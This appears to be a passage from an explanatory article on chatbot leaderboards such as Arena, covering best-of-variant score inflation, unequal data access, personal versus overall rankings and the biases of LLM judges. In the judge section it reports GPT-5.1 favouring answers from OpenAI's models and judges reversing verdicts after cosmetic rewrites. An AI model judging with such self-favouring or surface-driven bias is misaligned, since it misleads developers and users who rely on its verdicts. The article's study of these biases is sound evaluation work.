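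Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical, because every score is partly luck. The researchers demonstrated this by entering Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Arena's *Our Response* correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from that noise.

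The benefit is larger when a developer tests more variants and when the scores are noisier. The margins for the two copies imply that each score has a standard error of roughly 10 points. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 10 identical models would score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replies that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people vote on the released model.

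Fresh votes remove the luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing among variants that really differ. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena approves of developers using votes to find their best model. The researchers worry that developers will find the model that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best one for other purposes.

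Arena also said it published scores only for models that developers had released, so that no one could simply report the highest score from testing. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing. If a company can test dozens of models and publish only one score, the public can't tell how much of its success came from repeated attempts.

The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. Arena says the share for open models is 40.9 per cent when it includes those with downloadable weights, such as Llama. The researchers' figures for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6 per cent, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

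This access could help developers tailor models to the ranking. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have judged the model.

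Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model before release, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. This deals with scores that were high by chance, but Arena still doesn't publish scores for variants that developers decide not to release.

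### One ranking for many users

Even a ranking free of these problems may be a poor guide for an individual. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) selected the 115 users who had made at least 25 comparisons in an early public collection of Arena votes. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each personal ranking with the overall one.

When researchers ranked chatbots using the Bradley-Terry model, individual users' rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation was below 0.1 for 57 per cent of users. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

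The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 when the researchers used Elo ratings. Such a large difference between the two formulas suggests that the result depends partly on the method. Users entered an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. If a model wins all of its comparisons for a user, Bradley-Terry has no finite best-fitting score for it. Elo changes a model's score by less than 32 points per comparison here, so a few lucky wins have a limited effect.

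A user with average tastes could therefore get an unusual personal ranking by chance. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers could simulate 115 voters who all share the overall preferences, give each the same number of votes as a real user, and calculate the correlations again. Tastes do differ, as shown by the minority of Community Alignment raters who preferred paragraphs to bullet points, but the correlation of 0.04 probably makes tastes look more different than they are.

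### LLM judges in place of voters

LLM judges can compare thousands of answers in the time it takes to collect a few human votes, and many developers use them to estimate how a model would rank. But the judges' preferences don't always match people's.

A well-known early example is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo judged a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The win rate depended heavily on length, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

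P(chatbot preferred to baseline) = sigmoid(model term + w × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + prompt term)

The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline model. The researchers set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length.

They tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

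| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so if the improvement is real, the judge had probably favoured length even more than voters did. A close match with Arena doesn't show that a judge detects factual errors. Dubois and colleagues suspected that voters might focus on surface features.

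More recently, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for differences between human and model verdicts without listing them in advance. They applied Movva and colleagues' method to 27,734 pairs of answers from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, comparing the original human verdicts with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models agreed with the humans about 70 per cent of the time.

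All three LLMs favoured answers based on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. People were also more likely than the LLMs to favour answers about personal growth and resilience over answers about emotions and empathy. GPT-5.1 and Claude were less likely than people to choose answers that complied with harmful requests. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, though the handling of inappropriate requests may explain some of that gap.

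On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1's choices matched users' votes only about 30 per cent of the time. Random choices would match 50 per cent of the time, so GPT-5.1 systematically favoured the comments that users liked less. On academic questions, it favoured longer, more formal comments, while users preferred short, informal ones. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers from the main collection, so the comparison mainly concerns taste and can't show whether LLMs or people are better at spotting mistakes.

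*Auditing the Judge* identifies features that may have swayed an LLM judge in cases where it disagreed with human raters. It then adds such a feature to answers on which the judge and raters had agreed, and counts how often the judge changes its verdict. The version published in November 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, drew on 1,830 unanimous disagreements from five datasets.

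| Feature of the rewritten answer | Average share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers turned answers into comprehensive lists, and 36.6 per cent in a separate test that changed their length. A regression similar to style control corrected about 32 per cent of the shifts caused by these biases. The lists may also have added content, so some reversals could have been reasonable.

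Judges also differ in their biases. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, Llama and Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, and GPT-4o had almost no average preference. GPT-4o's many reversals may be consistent with that average, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out.

Newer judges are not clearly less biased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), twelve bias tests changed 9.7% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using several offers limited protection.

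People seem to resist some of the cues that affect LLMs. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduates compared answers with and without added cues, such as a claim that most people agreed or an appeal to authority. The cues made no meaningful difference to their ratings. The raters were careful and paid, so hurried voters might be easier to sway.

How well an LLM judge can replace human raters also depends on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated with the average of three human raters' scores at 0.58 for image generation, but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. A developer should therefore compare a judge with human raters on the specific task before trusting its rankings.

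### How to read a ranking

Before using a ranking, it helps to know who voted. A model preferred by Arena's self-selected voters or SEAL Showdown's young graduates may suit a teacher or a retired patient less well.

A model's ranking depends on the prompts as well as the voters. Arena has separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5 per cent of the total. These rankings can be more relevant than the overall list, but they are based on fewer votes and so have wider margins of error. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The comparisons Arena now takes from ordinary chats tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and more programming, so a model's score can change even if the model and the voters' tastes stay the same.

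Few voters will look up a drug interaction before voting, so their votes may not reflect whether an answer is accurate on such points. Movva and colleagues found that votes for unsafe answers can also distort the scores.

Arena's newer ranking covers agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks with software tools. It relies partly on behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, instead of votes. These measures can also be misleading. Until October 2026, one scored how quickly an agent recovered from failed commands, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit.

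Someone choosing a chatbot can use a relevant ranking to pick a few candidates whose margins of error overlap, then give them the same real tasks with their names hidden. Some of the tasks should have answers the person already knows, because confident errors are otherwise as easy to miss in a private test as on Arena.
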